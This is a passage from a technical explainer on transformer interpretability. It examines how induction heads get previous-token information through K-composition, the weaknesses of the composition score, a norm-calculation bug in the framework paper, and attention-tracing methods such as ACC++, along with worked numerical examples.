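Normalisation also complicates the sum, because most transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention layer, which makes every term depend on the size of the others. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their formulas because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, apart from a scale that varies between positions. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) points out that other interpretability work ignores normalisation too.

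Because the scale varies, a component can weaken the match without writing anything that the induction head reads. Suppose the previous-token signal at B has length 3, and the rest of the vector there has length 4 and is at right angles to it. The whole vector has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the signal is 0.6. If another component adds a vector of length 12 at right angles to both, the total length is 13 and the signal drops to 0.23. This lowers a match score of 5 to 1.9, and B's share of the attention in A B C A falls from 98% to 70%.

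With RoPE, the path is still linear, but the rotation makes the product of weights different for each distance between query and key, so no single product describes an induction head's connection to an earlier head.

### The composition score

To find connected heads from the weights alone, Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score. For K-composition it is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

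W_OV belongs to the earlier head and W_QK to the later one. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the earlier head writes mostly into directions that the later head's keys read strongly.

A residual stream with two coordinates is enough for an example. The first coordinate is 1 if the token is A, and the second is 1 if the token before it is A. A previous-token head reads the first coordinate and writes the second. The induction head reads the first in its query and the second in its key. With semicolons between the rows,

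W_OV = [0 0; 1 0]

W_QK = [0 1; 0 0]

W_QK W_OV = [1 0; 0 0]

All three norms are 1, so the score is 1. The product pairs an A in the query with an A just before the candidate, which is the match induction needs. A head that writes A into the first coordinate instead has W_OV = [1 0; 0 0]. Its product with W_QK is zero, so it scores 0. A head that writes A into both coordinates has W_OV = [1 0; 1 0], with a norm of √2, and scores 0.71.

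Scores in real models are usually much smaller. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, two random matrices score about 1/√768, or 0.036. Two heads that shared the same 64 dimensions and used them all equally would score only 1/√64, or 0.125. A connection through fewer dimensions can score higher. Elhage and colleagues subtract the score expected from random matrices of the same shape, but real differences between heads can still be small.

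### What the score can get wrong

The post *formalizing composition* treats this score as one candidate measure among others and analyses it through singular vectors. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Let v_k be the directions that the induction head's keys read, with strengths σ_k, and let u_l be the directions that the earlier head writes, with strengths τ_l. The square of the score's numerator is then

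Σ_k Σ_l σ_k² τ_l² (v_k · u_l)²

This sum doesn't depend on what the earlier head reads or what the query contains, so it can't show whether the two heads match a token with itself. Reversing the sign of W_OV would make the induction head avoid the right position, but the score would stay the same. Elhage and colleagues checked the matching separately, using eigenvalues.

Heads that together supply a strong signal can all have low scores. Suppose three heads each write the previous token with a strength of 1 into the direction the keys read, and something else with a strength of 3 into a direction the keys don't read. Each head's W_OV has a norm of √10, so each scores 0.32. Together, they supply a signal three times as strong as the one from the dedicated head in the example, which scored 1.

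The K-composition score can leave out a signal that passes through an MLP. If a head writes only into directions that the MLP reads and the induction head doesn't, the score is 0, even if the MLP passes the whole signal on to the keys.

A high score can also be misleading. W_OV doesn't determine where a head attends, so a head that always attended to the current token would score 1 if it had the same W_OV as the previous-token head. The directions that two heads share may also be barely active on real text, or a component between the heads may erase the signal. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which may mean that these neurons delete information from the residual stream.

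### The bug in the framework paper

Elhage and colleagues explain in a published correction that a bug in calculating this norm affected the first diagram in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

Their library sped up calculations by reordering products of low-rank matrices. This is safe for a trace or for nonzero eigenvalues, because AB and BA have the same ones, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For K-composition, the library should have computed the norm of

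W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V

It actually computed the norm of one of these:

W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T

W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O

Both faulty versions contain W_V W_Q^T, which compares what the earlier head reads with what the later head's query reads. In the two-coordinate example, the previous-token head and the query both read the first coordinate, so every version gives 1. For another head that both reads from and writes into the second coordinate, the correct norm is still 1, but both faulty versions give 0.

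The bug therefore highlighted the kind of match between an induction head and a previous-token head, and filtered out other connections, including those from the head that attends to the last several tokens. According to the correction, the bug affected only one diagram, and the previous-token head is as important as before. But even in this model, whose structure seemed particularly simple, the induction heads probably get previous-token information from more than one head.

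### Searching for a channel in the weights

The corrected score is also hard to use in larger models. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) calculated it for GPT-2 small and found that heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random heads.

Splitting each head's matrix into its 64 singular pieces and scoring each piece separately gave clearer results. The main test used sentences about two people, such as Mary and John, in which one name appears twice and the model should end with the other. Head 9.9, a "mover head", copies a name to the output, while several "inhibition heads" lower its attention to the repeated name. One piece of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. In most of the inhibition heads, deleting the highest-scoring piece weakened the inhibition by 7 to 14%.

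This worked for connections to the queries and values of later heads, but not to their keys. In Merullo and colleagues' example of K-composition, between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, none of head 4.11's pieces stood out.

One likely reason is the amount of information involved. An inhibition head can rely mostly on one number that indicates the first name or the second, while a previous-token head may have to distinguish thousands of tokens, which takes many directions. If all 64 pieces contributed equally, none would stand out, even if the connection were strong.

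Cao and colleagues showed, through deletions in head 5.5, that a few directions can still be decisive on a particular sentence. They also found that, at the word "went", head 4.11 writes to a general component for words that follow a name and to a narrower one for words that follow names like "John", "James" and "Joan". These results are compatible with those of Merullo and colleagues, because the weights reflect everything the two heads could exchange, while a sentence about names may use only a small part of it.

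Merullo and colleagues also found a high-scoring connection that mattered little for their task. Of all the heads before layer 9, head 8.3 had the piece most strongly connected to head 9.9's queries, but deleting that piece changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 attends from verbs to suitable nouns, such as from "eating" to "pork", so it may affect head 9.9 on other texts. Artificially strengthening head 8.3's output raised head 9.9's attention to the same words from 9% to 12% on average, though not consistently.

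### Tracing what caused the attention

A newer approach combines the weights with the model's activity on a particular text. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) found that, with the right choice of directions for each head, only a few directions contribute much to a given attention score. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella turned this finding into a search problem they call attention-causal communication (ACC). Given that a head attends from i to j, they look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to j if those components had written nothing into that subspace.

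They first replaced softmax with a simpler quantity, the score at j minus the average score at all other positions. In the table of sources above, this is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, and the MLP term, which is the same at every position, correctly contributes nothing. But the average weights a strong competitor and an irrelevant token equally, which softmax does not.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, work with softmax itself in an improved version called ACC++. For the key side, it has four steps:

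1. Split the residual stream at every available position into the outputs of earlier components.
2. Split W_QK into singular pieces, and treat each combination of a component and a key direction as a possible signal. For head 5.5 in GPT-2 small, this gives 66 × 64 = 4,224 candidates.
3. Estimate how much each candidate raises the attention on j, allowing for what it adds at competing positions.
4. Remove the candidates from all positions, starting with the most important, until the attention on j falls below a threshold. In the main experiments, the threshold is 2.5 times the attention that j would get if all positions shared it equally.

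The method reports the removed candidates as signals, then repeats the process for the heads that produced them. All of this uses a single run of the model.

This procedure suits redundant heads better than removing one head at a time. Take the earlier example of three redundant heads that each add 3 to the match score at B, and suppose each does so through one direction. In A B C A, the last signal alone gives B 87% of the attention, which is above the 62.5% threshold, so the method has to remove all three. With one match among 1,000 positions, the last signal alone gives B about 2%, which is above the 0.25% threshold, so the method again lists all three heads.

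ACC++ can also handle RoPE. Franco and colleagues apply the rotation to the residual vectors before they reach W_QK, so each head needs only one fixed matrix. This requires the query and key matrices to have full rank, which they checked in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

On sentences about two people, the average traced circuit in GPT-2 small had 85 components and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for the original ACC. Most signals used only one direction. Removing signals often changed the model's performance on the task, while removing random signals had much weaker effects.

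Some of these circuits show several components supplying one kind of information to a key. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads add a feature at "Kelly" that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". This feature helps head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". In a sentence with the names in the other order, five MLP layers and one attention head mark the correct name as a proper noun. The supplier can also change with the wording, since head 3.2 in one circuit receives much the same query-side information as head 4.7 in the other. (A language model wrote the labels, so they are only suggestive.)

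These are examples of K-composition from many sources, but neither feature is the identity of the previous token. Franco and colleagues tested the names task, year comparisons and pronoun choice, none of which isolates induction. Neither ACC study reports a separate induction experiment.

ACC++ alone would not be enough for that purpose, because it doesn't trace what caused an MLP's output. If previous-token information reached the keys through an MLP, the trace would end there. Researchers could change only the token before the candidate and see which of the listed signals changed. They could then hold individual heads fixed to find out which ones supplied the MLP's information.

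### From small models to large ones

Without direct measurements of the keys in large models, the usual account depends on an argument from small models:

1. Large models contain heads that behave like induction heads.
2. In small models, K-composition with a previous-token head produces this behaviour.
3. Induction heads develop in much the same way in small and large models.
4. Large models therefore use the same mechanism.

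Elhage and colleagues write of induction heads in large models that "the basic building block of their construction is K-composition with a previous token ...". Olsson and colleagues use continuity between small and large models as one of six lines of evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in both.

The first premise is well supported if it concerns only behaviour on repeated random tokens. But Variengien warns in *Some common confusion about induction heads* that the standard test reveals little about what a head does on ordinary text. Some heads may process context in complicated ways and fall back on induction only when random tokens offer nothing else to use. In GPT-2 small, induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 and mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 all rank in the top 10% on both parts of the test, but the two groups do different jobs in sentences about Mary and John. Heads that pass the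 same test may therefore differ in what their keys contain.

The second premise is only partly true. Small models use the textbook path, but the causal scrubbing results and the corrected diagram show that other paths also contribute. The clearest examples also come from models without MLP layers, which therefore lack some of the possible sources of previous-token information.

The third premise, continuity, is mainly evidence about behaviour. In the sequence A B C A, B gets 98% of the attention whether one head adds 5 to the match score, five heads add 1 each, or fifty heads add 0.1 each. All three models would do equally well on the standard test, so as models grew, the signal could spread gradually over more heads without any break in the curves.

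Olsson and colleagues tracked one quantity related to the mechanism. For each head, they calculated the trace of the matrix in the textbook K-composition term, which is large when the matrix matches tokens with themselves, and scaled it by how closely the earlier head resembles an ideal previous-token head. A high value is evidence that the textbook path exists in the weights, but it doesn't show how much of the key's information comes through that path. The scaling also counts partial heads less, so the measure would underestimate a signal spread across many of them.

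Large models probably use the textbook path to some extent, though this doesn't strictly follow from its use in small models. Training finds the path easily in small models, and it is still available in larger ones. Ablations in Llama-3.1-8B also show that a few previous-token heads can matter a great deal in a large model, although they don't isolate the effect of those heads through the induction heads' keys. The evidence from small models doesn't establish that the path is still the only one in large models, or even the main one.

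### How much of the textbook account survives

The claim that large models do induction by K-composition with a previous-token head can be read in two ways. The strong reading is that one head supplies the previous-token information in an induction head's keys. The weak reading is only that earlier components of some kind supply it.

The weak claim has support that doesn't depend on continuity. Information has to move between positions, and models with RoPE lack the position vectors that pointer arithmetic needs, so the keys are the most plausible place for the previous-token information. The weak claim still holds if an MLP changes the signal on its way to the keys.

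The strong claim that a single head supplies all the previous-token information fails even in the small models that Singh and colleagues and Redwood Research studied, where several heads contributed. The weaker claim that one head contributes more than any other fits both models better, and it also fits the terms listed for the masked diffusion models.

This moderate version is close to Variengien's view in *Some common confusion about induction heads*. If an explanation may include only one path each for the keys, queries and values, Variengien expects the textbook circuit to recover more of the model's performance than any other choice. That makes it the best short description, although the real heads use many more paths. Variengien leaves open whether the description is mostly true with some details missing, or covers only a small part of what the heads do. Because the description is incomplete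 even for two-layer models, Variengien considers it too optimistic to explain a head in layer 28 of a 10-billion-parameter model from its behaviour on random tokens.

There is always a strongest path, but how well it summarizes the whole depends on how much more it contributes than the others. In the table of sources above, the previous-token head alone would give B 87% of the attention, compared with 98% for all the sources together, so that head is a reasonable summary. If fifty heads each added 0.1 instead, any one of them alone would give B only 27%, barely more than the 25% it would get from an equal split among four positions. A useful short description would then have to cover a group of heads, such as those in which Braun and colleagues found a shared query-key mechanism for attending to recent tokens.
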